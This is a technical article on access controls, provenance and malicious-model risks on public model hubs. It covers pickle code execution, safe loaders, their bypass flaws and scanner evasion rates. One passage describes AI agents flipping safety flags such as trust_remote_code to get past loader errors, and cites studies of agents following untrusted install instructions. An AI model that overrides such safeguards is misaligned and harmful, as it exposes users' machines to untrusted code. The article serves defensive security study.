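# Access controls and provenance for public model repositories serving automated clients

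## How a model repository works and what an automated download is

A model repository, or hub, is a public service that stores machine-learning models and datasets and distributes them over the internet. The company Hugging Face runs the best-known one, the Hugging Face Hub. Anyone can publish there, and most public files are free to download without an account. Hugging Face built the service for people who browse, pick a model and download it, but much of the traffic now comes from programs: test runs, servers that download a model as they start up, and AI agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools and search for and download files by themselves. Access controls and provenance are two kinds of safeguard for this traffic. Access controls determine who may download or change a file, and how often. Provenance is a checkable record of who made a file, from what, and by which process.

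Each model on the Hub has its own folder, which is also called a "repository". Hugging Face describes these repositories as version-controlled folders built on Git, the tool programmers use to track changes to source code. A typical one holds the weights (the numbers produced by training, often many gigabytes), a configuration file that describes the model's architecture, tokenizer files that specify how to split text into units, and a model card that describes the model for human readers. Some also hold a template for formatting conversations, or program code. Each of these files is called an artifact.

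Git handles very large files poorly, so the folder's history contains only a small pointer file for each one, and the actual contents are stored separately. OmniGenBench's *Model & Dataset Downloading*, a guide to a genomics toolkit, describes users who copied a repository with an incomplete Git installation and received 100-byte pointers instead of gigabytes of weights. Most clients now avoid Git. *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025), Hugging Face's history of its Python client library, dates the change to June 2022, when uploads over ordinary web requests became available. By October 2025, the storage behind the Hub held more than 77 petabytes in six million repositories. It splits files into 64-kilobyte chunks, so after a small change to a large file, only the chunks that differ need to be transferred.

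### From a name to a loaded model

Most downloads begin with a line of code such as `AutoModel.from_pretrained("organisation/model")`, which uses Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. This line starts a series of steps, each relying on an assumption that the program does not check.

An automated download starts with the model's name, which the client library inserts into a web address using a fixed template. The template is among the constants in Zitnik Lab's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, a copy of the library's download module. The part of the name before the slash is the namespace, the account that owns the model. Only the spelling of the name connects the request to the organisation its author intended. If the author mistyped the name, or if the account has a new owner, the request still succeeds whenever a model exists at that address.

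The library then chooses a revision, which is one fixed state of the repository. The line above doesn't specify one, so the library uses the `main` branch, and the server returns whatever state `main` points to at that moment. The user is therefore relying on everyone who can write to the repository, including anyone who has stolen a password or access token from one of them.

The library then requests `config.json` and uses it to determine which weight files to fetch. Large models come in numbered pieces, with an index file listing them. For each file, the library typically sends a HEAD request, which returns details such as the file's size and an identifying hash, and a GET request, which returns the contents. Encryption on the connection establishes that the client has reached Hugging Face's servers, but gives no information about who uploaded the files.

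The files then go into a cache, a folder on the local disk. Since 2022 the machine-learning libraries on a machine have shared one cache, with explicit versions, so a second program that needs the same model can skip the download. Because the cache is shared, any process that can write to it can change what the next program loads.

Loading is the last step and the riskiest. The library turns the stored files back into objects in memory, which is called deserialization. With pickle, an older storage format, deserialization can execute instructions inside the file. Some repositories also include their own code for the library to run. In both cases, the code runs with all the permissions of the program that called it, so it can use that program's files, network access and stored passwords.

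No person has to look at anything during the download. This was convenient when a researcher typed the line of code and watched the result, and it also lets a server run the same line unattended.

### Revisions and pinning

Every saved state of a repository has a commit hash, a string of 40 characters that Git computes from the list of files, their contents and the commit before it. Changing a single byte in any file produces a different hash. The commit hash covers large weight files indirectly, through pointer files that each contain a separate hash of the real file's bytes.

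A branch name such as `main`, by contrast, is a label that the publisher moves with every upload. In jkorstad's *hf-model-downloads*, a small application on the Hub, `main` points to the last of three commits, which has the shortened hash 511dd2d. A fourth upload would move the label, and every program that requests `main` would get the new files without any change to its own code.

Pinning means requesting a version by its hash. In the line above, this means adding the argument `revision="..."`, with the full hash between the quotation marks. The program then gets the same version every time or gets an error. Once the files are in the cache, the library can read them without contacting the Hub. A faulty or malicious server could still send the wrong bytes for the right hash, which the client can detect only by recomputing the hashes from the data it received.

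Pinning has drawbacks, which may explain why example code still so often uses a plain name. Somebody has to choose the hash, ideally after examining the files, and update it when the publisher fixes a fault. If the pinned version is malicious, clients will keep downloading it. A pin also covers only one repository. A configuration file can point to code in a second repository, and that code needs its own pin.

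### Unaltered, attributable, documented, safe

Discussions of model security often treat four separate questions as one: whether a file is unaltered, who published it, how they made it, and whether it is safe to run.

A matching hash shows a file's integrity, meaning that it is byte for byte the one somebody published. This holds only if the expected hash came by a different route from the file, because a server that can swap the file can also swap the hash displayed beside it.

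The account name is the usual evidence of who published a file, but it is weak evidence because an intruder with the right access token can upload under the owner's name. A signature made with a key that the publisher keeps elsewhere is better evidence. It is harder to verify how the publisher made the model. The model card may name the training data and the earlier model that the new one is based on, but these are the publisher's own claims, and nothing in the weights confirms them. An attestation, which is a signed statement about how an artifact was made, at least ties such claims to a key.

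None of this guarantees that a file is safe. A malicious file can reach the user exactly as its author wrote it, under the author's real name and with an accurate description of how it was built. A file of unknown origin may be harmless to load if its format holds only numbers, although the model could still behave badly once it is running. Safety also depends on the machine, because the same file can do more damage on a server that holds customer data than in an isolated test environment.

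jkorstad's page on the Hub shows the word "verified" on the latest commit and "Safe" on each of the five files. "Verified" refers to a signature on the commit, and "Safe" to the result of a scan. Readers could easily confuse the two, and neither indicates how the author built the application.

### Programs that fetch models

An automated client is any program that makes requests without a person choosing each one. The simplest is a build job, which tests or packages software whenever a programmer changes the code. It usually starts on a fresh machine with an empty cache, so a team that changes its code forty times a day may download the same model forty times. Containers, which are packaged programs that a hosting system starts and stops as demand varies, can also download the same model repeatedly. If the package leaves out the weights, every new copy downloads them when it starts, so downloads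 from the Hub rise sharply when a website gets a surge of visitors.

An inference server keeps a model in memory and answers queries from other programs. It may run for weeks without a download, but on each restart it can send a HEAD request to check whether `main` points to a new commit. Crawlers mostly collect model descriptions rather than weights. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI development, runs a crawler. Its methodological note, *Hugging Face*, describes retrieving authors, descriptions, download numbers and tags through the Hub's programming interface.

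In all these cases, a person wrote down the model's name, or at least the rule for selecting it. The name is in a script or settings file, where a colleague can review it, a security team can search for it, and anyone can pin it to a specific version.

An agent can choose and download a model without a person reviewing the choice. Given an instruction such as "transcribe these recordings", it may search the Hub, compare a few model cards, choose a model and download the files within a minute. The model's name may never appear in any file that a person reads. The agent bases its choice mostly on names, cards and tags written by uploaders, so an uploader who wants to attract agents has some influence over which model they choose. Uploaders don't have this influence over a build job whose script specifies the model by name. An agent can also run what it has downloaded and try another model if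 the first attempt fails.

Agents publish to model repositories as well as download from them. Coding agents' activities on the Hub include searching for models, building and uploading datasets, training models and launching applications, according to a dataset on agent traffic (Hugging Face, 2026). The dataset begins after Hugging Face introduced labels for such clients in April.

### What a download count measures

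The Hub's public download figures don't show how much traffic each kind of client produces. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the server counts every GET or HEAD request for certain "query files" as one download. By default, these are `config.json` and a few similar files. Counting only these files prevents a model split into thirty pieces from being counted thirty times.

The rule produces some odd counts. An inference server that restarts with a full cache and only checks whether `config.json` has changed adds a download, although no weights are transferred. A program that reads a pinned model straight from its cache adds nothing. Fetching only the weights can also go uncounted, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* Every file in GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file, counts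 separately, so copying a repository with eight versions of a model adds eight downloads.

Dataset downloads are counted differently. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, all files downloaded to one IP address within five minutes count as a single download. Dataset and model counts are therefore not comparable, and downloads by several people in an office that shares one address may be counted as one.

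Hugging Face's own hosted service has also added to download totals. In jodiak's thread *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the owner of a private model asked why it showed about 11 downloads when nobody had used it. A Hugging Face staff member replied that the company's hosted service loaded models in the ordinary way, which raised the counter. Another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, records all-time counts falling for reasons that users could not establish from outside the company.

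Paying publishers can get more detailed download data. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes an add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan that exports one line per request for an organisation's own models, including the method and status code. A publisher can use the export to separate HEAD checks from real transfers and estimate unique downloaders. For organisations that download models, Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* shows administrators how many bytes each member downloaded and the date of the last download, but not which repositories, revisions or files were involved, so a company that wants to know what its own build jobs and agents fetched has to keep its own logs.

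Download totals on Hugging Face are too large to come mainly from people clicking buttons. Friedman (2026), in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, found that the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026 had 2.81 billion downloads over the previous 30 days. Hugging Face (2026) reported having 13 million users in 2025. Even if all of them had been active, they would have had to average more than 200 downloads each in those 30 days to reach that total. The top model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts sentences into lists of numbers for search systems, had 255.4 million downloads, or about 99 a second. These figures are good evidence that programs account for most downloads, but they do not show what percentage, or which downloads came from build jobs and which from agents.

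### Scale and concentration

The Hub has grown quickly. AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025) estimates that the first million models took more than 1,000 days, counted from the start of its tracking in March 2022, and that the second million took 335. The number of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

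Hugging Face published its autumn report, Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), on 30 November. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary, puts the totals at more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces (hosted applications). Users and programs created about 2 million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of the year. In September, clients that labelled themselves as agents created roughly one in seven new repositories.

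Few of these repositories get much use. According to the summer report, 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads ever. With 2.96 million repositories in total, the heavily used group numbers about 44,000 and the rarely downloaded group about 2.5 million.

The most-downloaded models are mostly old and small. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the same report, notes that thirteen of the 25 most-downloaded models date from 2022 and none from 2026. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 drew 1.55 billion downloads in seven months but has only 5,156 "likes", the Hub's equivalent of a bookmark, or about 300,000 downloads per like. The most likely explanation is that programmers wrote the model's name into scripts years ago and those scripts are still running.

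The concentration of downloads helps with those scripts, because checking and pinning about 44,000 repositories would cover nearly all of the counted downloads. But an agent that searches can get results that include any of the other 2.9 million repositories, where few earlier users have had the chance to notice a problem.

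## 2019 to 2025: model files that run code when loaded

Loading one of those little-used models can run code that its uploader wrote. A pickle file can hold this code alongside the weights, and several of the smaller files in a repository can also cause a library to run code.

### How pickle runs code

Pickle is built into Python and can save almost anything a program holds in memory, which made it convenient for researchers with unusual models. PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, adopted it for model files.

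A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. The interpreter runs them in order, keeps intermediate results on a stack, and returns the item on top of the stack at the end as the loaded object. Most instructions are harmless, such as those that create a number, start a list or put an item into it. But one kind imports a function by name, and another calls the function with whatever arguments the file supplies.

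The import and call instructions exist because some objects can't be rebuilt from plain values. A block of weights, for example, may need a function that reads its numbers from a second file. The object's class can name that function, and pickle writes the name and arguments into the file. But the format doesn't restrict which function a file can name, so an attacker can choose one that runs operating-system commands. The call happens during loading, before the program has a model to inspect. The same file can contain a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

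Security researchers have warned since 2011 that pickle files can run code when loaded. In *PICKLEBALL*, a study of safer ways to load these files, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) describe harmful models on the Hub that stole credentials or gave an outsider remote control of the machine. They also found that in March 2025, about 45% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files, and 29 of the 100 most-downloaded models came in no other format.

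Monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of differences between pickle interpreters. That figure overstates exposure because about 1.7 billion of those downloads went to repositories that also offered a safer format. The Hub's counter mostly tracks requests for `config.json`, so it doesn't show which weight file a client downloaded. The more than 400 million monthly downloads of pickle-only repositories are a better indicator of exposure.

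### Code, configuration, templates and dataset scripts

Loading a model can also run code that isn't in a pickle file. Some new model designs don't fit the architectures built into the Transformers library, so their publishers add Python files to the repository. The library downloads and runs these files if the user passes the argument `trust_remote_code=True`, whatever format the weights are in.

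*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million repositories on the Hugging Face Hub, or 1.74%. The share was 4.65% on ModelScope, a Chinese hub run by Alibaba. All 26 models on PyTorch Hub relied on custom code. That hub dates from 2019 and loads models directly from GitHub repositories. The Hugging Face share is small, but it includes prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1. Nearly two-thirds of the repositories with custom code are for generating text.

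Siddiq and colleagues also ran automated code checkers on these files. Most of the warnings concerned untidy programming, and most of the matches from a malware-signature tool came from a rule that recognises a 3D graphics format. These results are evidence of carelessness more than planted attacks. But one checker flagged 3,803 places where the code made further unsafe downloads from the Hub, so pinning the first repository to one version may not pin everything its code downloads.

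Configuration files are a less obvious way to run code. `config.json` holds only data, but it can name a class for the library to load, and that class may be defined in a Python file in the same repository or another one. The library therefore has to check for the user's permission wherever it turns a name into running code. If it misses one check, a repository can run code even when the user has not set the flag that allows it.

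A chat model expects each conversation in a particular layout, with markers between the speakers' turns, and the repository supplies a chat template that produces it. These templates are written in Jinja, a small language with conditions and loops that web developers use to fill in pages. The template runs each time a conversation is formatted, so an untrusted template can run long after the model has loaded. Transformers runs templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment. According to Jinja's *Sandbox* documentation, the sandbox can intercept and block access to attributes, method calls and operators. In the documentation's example, a template may call a function it has been given but gets an error when it tries to read the function's internal code. A template that gets around these restrictions can run code inside the host program. NVIDIA's *Security* page describes this risk for another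 tool that renders users' templates.

Loading a dataset could also run code. For years, a dataset repository could include a Python script that downloaded and arranged the data, and Hugging Face's `datasets` library ran the script when a user asked for the dataset by name. The user had even less reason to expect this than someone loading a model.

### Safetensors

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the shape and position of each block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything, so a loader doesn't have to decide which calls to allow. Kellas and colleagues note that the format is considered secure after independent audits.

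Loading only safetensors files prevents attacks that use pickle to run code, but a repository can still pair a safetensors file with custom code or a malicious template. The format also stores only weights, so the code that defines the model must come from either a trusted library or the uploader.

Old pickle files also remain available, because publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version for older programs. Kellas and colleagues found that Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were released as safetensors, but other people redistributed adapted versions with an extra pickle file of training settings. Hugging Face's main libraries now use safetensors by default, according to Pyrastra's blog post *PyTorch 2.10 Is Out, Safetensors Joined the Foundation*. This default protects users only when a safetensors file is available.

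### PyTorch's weights-only loading

PyTorch kept pickle and restricted what it could do. In 2022, version 1.13 added a `weights_only` option to `torch.load`, the function that reads model files. With the option on, PyTorch reads the file with its own interpreter, which allows only a short list of functions, enough to rebuild blocks of numbers and simple values. If a file uses anything else, loading stops with an error.

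For two years the option was off by default. In November 2024, PyTorch's developers announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that they had turned it on by default in test builds and for version 2.6 onward. To justify the change, they cited a ByteDance intern who had attacked a large training cluster, partly by putting code into checkpoints, the saved states of a model in training. In the 2.6 release notes, they called the new default an important security improvement and warned that it would break existing programs.

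Kellas and colleagues found that 219 (15.4%) of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories contained at least one model that the approved list rejects. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Users can approve more functions, but they then have to judge whether each one is safe. They can also turn the protection off, and some libraries do this for them. Flair, a library for analysing text, disables it inside its loading function, so a programmer who uses flair never sees the setting.

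The restricted mode has also had flaws. In versions up to 2.5.1, a crafted file could run code even with `weights_only=True`, according to the security company Fluid Attacks. A thread on PyTorch's developer forum links this flaw, CVE-2025-32434, to a change that stops `torch.load` from passing files to a separate loader for another PyTorch format. Version 2.6.0, which changed the default, also fixed the flaw, so users who had turned the option on earlier had still been exposed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that before version 2.10.0 a crafted file could also corrupt memory in weights-only mode and possibly run code.

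I think that's still a large improvement on unrestricted pickle.

An attacker now has to find a flaw in the interpreter instead of just naming a function in the file. But the setting protects a program only if its installed version of PyTorch includes the fixes.

### The end of dataset scripts

Hugging Face first put dataset scripts behind the same `trust_remote_code` flag as model code. Then, in July 2025, version 4.0 of the `datasets` library dropped support for them, and no flag re-enables them. Datasets now have to be in ordinary data formats such as Parquet or CSV.

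Removing the feature was the cleanest of the fixes because it left no permission check to bypass. However, old datasets that nobody had converted stopped loading, and users can still run the scripts by installing an older version of the library. The change also covered only users' machines, and in July 2026 intruders got into Hugging Face through the dataset processing on its own servers.

### How safe are the "safe" modes?

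*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares five frameworks and five hubs. The researchers also looked for flaws in two loading methods that promised to restore a complete model securely. One was the "safe mode" of Keras, a framework closely tied to Google's TensorFlow. The other was Skops, a format from Hugging Face for scikit-learn, a library of traditional machine-learning methods. Both describe a model in JSON, a plain text data format. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run code when loaded.

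The Keras flaws show how hard it is to patch such a system. The first flaw let a model's description name an ordinary Python function in place of a layer, which Keras would then import and call. In Keras 3.9, the developers restricted imports to a short list of modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers then found functions inside Keras that they could use instead, including one that turned safe mode off. The third flaw was simpler, since Keras accepted `safe_mode=True` for files in an older format but didn't apply it. Google's security team declined to fix this, replying that it didn't consider safe mode a security boundary, but the Keras developers fixed it in version 3.11.3.

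Skops has users approve any unfamiliar types before loading a file. Its developers fixed three flaws. In two, the name Skops checked differed from the one it used, so a user could approve something as harmless as an integer and get a dangerous function. In the third, Skops silently switched to a pickle-based loader when it generated a model card.

These results indicate that a text format can be unsafe even if it contains no code. If a loader can build arbitrary objects from a description, the description works much like a program. In the words of Google's security team, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." That overstates the risk for a file that holds only weights, and none of the six flaws concerned safetensors.

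Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Average comfort with a piece of Keras code rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when it included `safe_mode=True`, and the number of respondents worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. PyTorch's `weights_only=True` raised comfort only from 5.9 to 7.0. The sample was small and came from social media and personal contacts, but the Keras effect was large. The word "safe" may account for some of that effect.

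### PickleBall: a separate policy for each library

PyTorch uses the same approved list for every model, so it rejects many harmless ones. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that works out a separate list for each library.

PickleBall starts with the library's source code and the class of model that the user expects to load. It finds the types of object that the class can contain, then the types that those can contain, and so on until it finds no new ones. If a class uses a special function to rebuild its objects, PickleBall adds that function to the list of permitted calls. It produces one list of names that a file may import and another of functions that the file may call. For most of the libraries tested, the first list had more than 750 names and the second had 61.

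A modified pickle interpreter then enforces the lists. It replaces any unlisted import with an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program later uses the placeholder. This lets a model load even if its file contains unneeded records left over from training.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 harmful files and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. It blocked every harmful file, as did PyTorch's weights-only mode. It loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), against 157 (62.3%) for weights-only mode. Nearly all the failures came from four libraries:

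| Library | Harmless models | Loaded in weights-only mode | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| Twelve others | 157 | 157 | 155 |

Many of the YOLO failures occurred because the models used different names for the same component. PickleBall loaded 96% of the harmless models outside the two YOLO libraries. Still, YOLO models are popular, and *DITTO* (2026), which presents a rival tool that scans files before loading, cites these failures as a weakness of restricted loaders.

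PickleBall's perfect score on harmful files calls for some caution, because existing scanners had found 82 of the 84 files and nobody had designed the files to defeat PickleBall. An attacker could try to combine permitted functions into something harmful, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work.

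### Flags and templates in 2026

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Transformers that let a crafted configuration file fetch and run code from another repository. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, the discoverer's account, confirms that this worked even with the remote-code flag off. INCIBE lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security gives a narrower range, starting at version 4.56.0 and only with the optional `kernels` package installed. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security identifies the release that introduced the flaw. By its account, the flaw went unfixed for about six months, until March 2026.

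Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, had several similar problems. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) records one bypass of the flag through custom components, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* records another in versions before 0.38.0. Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, lists a further fix on 27 October that changed how the library interprets the component names in a configuration file. So many bypasses in one year suggest that the libraries can turn a name into running code in too many ways for developers to guard each one reliably.

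Chat templates also needed repairs. OSV's *CVE-2026-9856* (2026) describes a flaw in which Transformers used template names from a repository as file names, so a crafted name could make it write a file outside the intended folder when the user saved the model. That flaw didn't involve the sandbox, which Transformers 5.22.2 tightened on 6 November 2026. The release note, as Releasebot reproduces it, doesn't describe the sandbox's weakness. The sandbox update protects only programs that use Transformers to format conversations, so other software that reads the same templates needs its own safeguards.

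### When nobody reads the warning

People misunderstand these flags too. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 developer discussions and found that some users thought `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to read a model's description, while others confused it with pinning. A person who types the flag can at least look at the repository first. In a build job, somebody may have set it years ago, and every run since has relied on that decision. If the job also requests `main`, the flag lets it run whatever code anyone with write access uploads next.

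Warnings and prompts work only when somebody is present to respond. PyTorch Hub used to print a warning and then run code from unfamiliar repositories. Version 2.11 asks for confirmation first, according to NewReleases' *pypi torch 2.11.0*, a copy of the release notes. On an unattended server nobody can answer, and the quickest fix is to set `trust_repo=True` permanently.

An agent told to get a model working can make that kind of repair by itself, because the error messages show how. When Transformers refuses to run custom code, its error message names the argument that would allow it. PyTorch's weights-only error also mentions the less restrictive setting, along with a warning. Searches of the research literature found no measurement of how often agents turn on `trust_remote_code`, or turn off `weights_only`, to get past an error.

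The closest evidence comes from software packages. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked nine combinations of model and harness to set up Python projects that contained traps. In one project, an error message recommended installing an unrelated package, and all nine refused in every run. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents were suspicious partly because the package was not in the project's list of requirements. They have less reason to suspect a flag that a genuine library names and the model card perhaps recommends.

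The agents did much worse when the bad instruction was in the project's own documentation. Six of the nine combinations installed a package from an untrusted outside server in all ten runs. Results also varied by harness. Claude Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted server on the local machine in all ten runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 with GitHub's Copilot CLI.

In another of the traps, Bagmar and Saraf gave the agents projects that required old versions of popular packages with published security flaws, among them the Jinja template engine. The agents installed the old version in all 270 runs, although Claude Opus 4.8 often mentioned the flaw afterwards. An agent that follows an old requirements file could also install a version of PyTorch or Transformers that predates the loader fixes described above. In a separate test with one such package, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in two of ten runs,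 and in all ten when explicitly instructed to check versions for known flaws.

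## 2024 to 2026: scanning uploads and what scanners miss

Safer loaders protect only the machines that run them, but a hub can reduce the risk for everyone by scanning files as publishers upload them. By 2024, there was clear evidence that some uploads were malicious. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues searched more than 705,000 models on the Hugging Face Hub in 2024 and identified 91 malicious ones. In another 2024 search by Casey and colleagues, 84% of the models the researchers' tool flagged were false alarms.

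Early in 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two more models on the Hub containing malicious code. Hugging Face was already scanning uploads, but its scanners had not marked either model unsafe. CyberScoop's *hugging face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes the ReversingLabs researcher Zanki, who blamed the Hub's reliance on a list of forbidden functions. Zanki wrote that such lists are "not scalable or adaptable as known threats morph".

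### What the Hub scans and what users see

Hugging Face scans every file at each commit or when somebody visits the repository's page, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. One of the scanners is ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. ClamAV doesn't detect attacks that use pickle, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, so the company added a separate scan for pickle files.

A pickle file normally names each function it imports, so a scanner can use static analysis to read those names without running the file. The Hub's scanner compares the names with an allowlist of harmless functions and a denylist of dangerous ones. It labels a file "safe" if every function is on the allowlist and "unsafe" if any is on the denylist. Otherwise, it labels the file "caution" and leaves the decision to the user.

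Hugging Face also added scanners from two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI. Code in a model file is often harmless, so JFrog's scanner checks any code it finds for signs of harmful use, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, covers Keras files as well as pickle, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI.

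Visitors to a repository see a badge beside each file, a list of the functions each pickle file imports, and a warning if any file is unsafe. A missing badge can mean that the scan is queued or running, or that it has failed. Hugging Face maintains its lists on a "best-effort" basis and tells users they are responsible for checking whether a file is safe.

Digregorio and colleagues found that none of the Hub's scanners supported Skops, although Hugging Face promotes it as a secure format. For unsupported formats, JFrog's scanner returned "not a model" and Protect AI's returned "No issue", which a user could easily take as approval.

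*DITTO* examined 9,544 pickle files in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The Hub had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and had no result for the other 685. *DITTO* inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. When nearly a third of files carry a "caution" label, users may stop reading the lists of imports, a "cry wolf" effect that *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes. Those who do read them may not recognise a dangerous function from its name.

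### Why lists of forbidden functions stay incomplete

A denylist can include only functions already known to be dangerous. Few of Python's own functions are obviously dangerous, but many other functions call them internally, and an attacker can use one of those instead. New library versions keep adding more. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), a complete denylist would have to cover virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice.

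Trail of Bits, a security company, therefore built its scanner, Fickling, to flag every function that isn't on an allowlist, so an attacker gains little by finding an obscure one. But Fickling also flags many of the thousands of harmless functions that models need from machine-learning libraries.

Some functions don't belong on either list. Most of the 21 "unsafe" files in the *DITTO* survey were YOLO image models, which used a general-purpose Python function to look up part of an object by name. That is a normal step in rebuilding the model, but an attacker could use the same function.

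A scanner also has to find the pickle data before it can check it. Libraries accept model files in many kinds of archive, some of them nested or long out of use. If a library can unpack a file that the scanner can't, the scanner misses any dangerous pickle data inside.

### How many malicious files get through

Liu and colleagues tested both weaknesses. They found 22 routes by which five widely used machine-learning libraries load pickle data, and for each route they made a test file containing an easily recognised harmful command. They then tried the open-source scanners PickleScan and ModelScan and the two services that Hugging Face and Protect AI ran on the Hub. All four missed 19 of the 22 routes. The researchers also collected 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, from Python and three common libraries. Protect AI's service missed 89% of these, and the other three scanners missed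 nearly all of them.

These figures come from a deliberate search for gaps, so they don't show what share of real attacks gets through. In response to the findings, Protect AI updated its scanner, and the Keras developers closed one of the routes. NVIDIA closed a route in NeMo, its model-building toolkit, but put off fixing another for a year because the fix would have made the software unusable.

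Newer tests suggest that vendors have made more progress on detecting harmful functions than on handling the different ways a file can be packaged. Ali and Case ran 2026 versions of the scanners on 15 harmful functions, some of them well known. PickleScan detected 11, and Fickling detected all 15. But when they tried ten ways of packaging or writing the file, the best of four static scanners detected only five.

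At least one attacker has used a gap in scanning that researchers had already published. On 27 March 2026, somebody used a packaging method that Liu and colleagues had described to upload a model to the Hub that tried to give an outsider control of any machine that loaded it. Ali and Case discovered it three days later. By then it had 108 downloads, and none of the Hub's scanners had flagged it.

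In *ShadowPickle* (July 2026), Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun tested attacks that involve more than the model file. They took 1,000 harmless models from the Hub, made three malicious versions of each, one for each type of attack, and ran five open-source defences on all 3,000 files. The defences missed the attack in 48.5% of the 15,000 tests, and in 63% of the tests of the strongest type.

Those averages combine very different results. PickleScan and ModelScan missed every harmful file. Fickling caught them all but also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models. ModelTracer, which runs a model and records its behaviour, caught 89% with no false alarms. PyTorch's weights-only mode, which blocked every harmful file in the PickleBall tests, stopped only 39 of the 1,000 files that used the strongest attack. When the researchers uploaded samples to the Hub, all five of its scanners missed the strongest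 attack, although Hugging Face's pickle scan marked the other two types as suspicious. ModelScope and GitHub had no scanners for model files.

These attacks work only if the victim installs or downloads something besides the model, usually because of instructions in the model card. A cautious person might refuse, but most of the agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests followed similar instructions in a project's documentation.

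### Scanners that examine what a file does

DITTO, released in October 2026, evaluates a file by how the file uses the functions it imports. It first unpacks the file as the library would, using the library's own loading code. It then follows the pickle instructions in order, but records each sensitive step, such as a function call, instead of running it. It keeps only the recorded steps that involve unfamiliar functions, plus whatever those steps depend on. A language model then classifies the shortened record by whether it looks like an attack or the normal rebuilding of a model.

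The researchers compared DITTO with three older scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates below cover only the files each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Files read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 seconds |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 seconds |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 seconds |
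| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 seconds |

A scanner can look much better than it is when its score leaves out the files it didn't read. In *Beyond F1* (2026), another comparison of scanners, ModelScan made no mistakes when it reached a verdict, but it reached one for only 67 of 135 groups of test files.

DITTO's accuracy depends on its language model. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default DeepSeek model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO still detected such an attack in a preliminary test, but that is little evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker. DITTO also skips functions on PyTorch's approved list, so it would probably miss the strongest ShadowPickle attack, which got past that list.

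Ali and Case's scanner, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in isolation. It records the model's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to the internet, and looks for harmful sequences. On the PickleBall test files, it flagged none of the 252 harmless models but caught only 47 of the 84 malicious ones. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and most of those just printed a message. Others worked only on Windows or needed software that wasn't installed. ModelShield could also miss an attack that waits for a certain date or input. Ali and Case recommend using it with static scanners, which can detect code that never runs during the test.

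### False alarms across three million repositories

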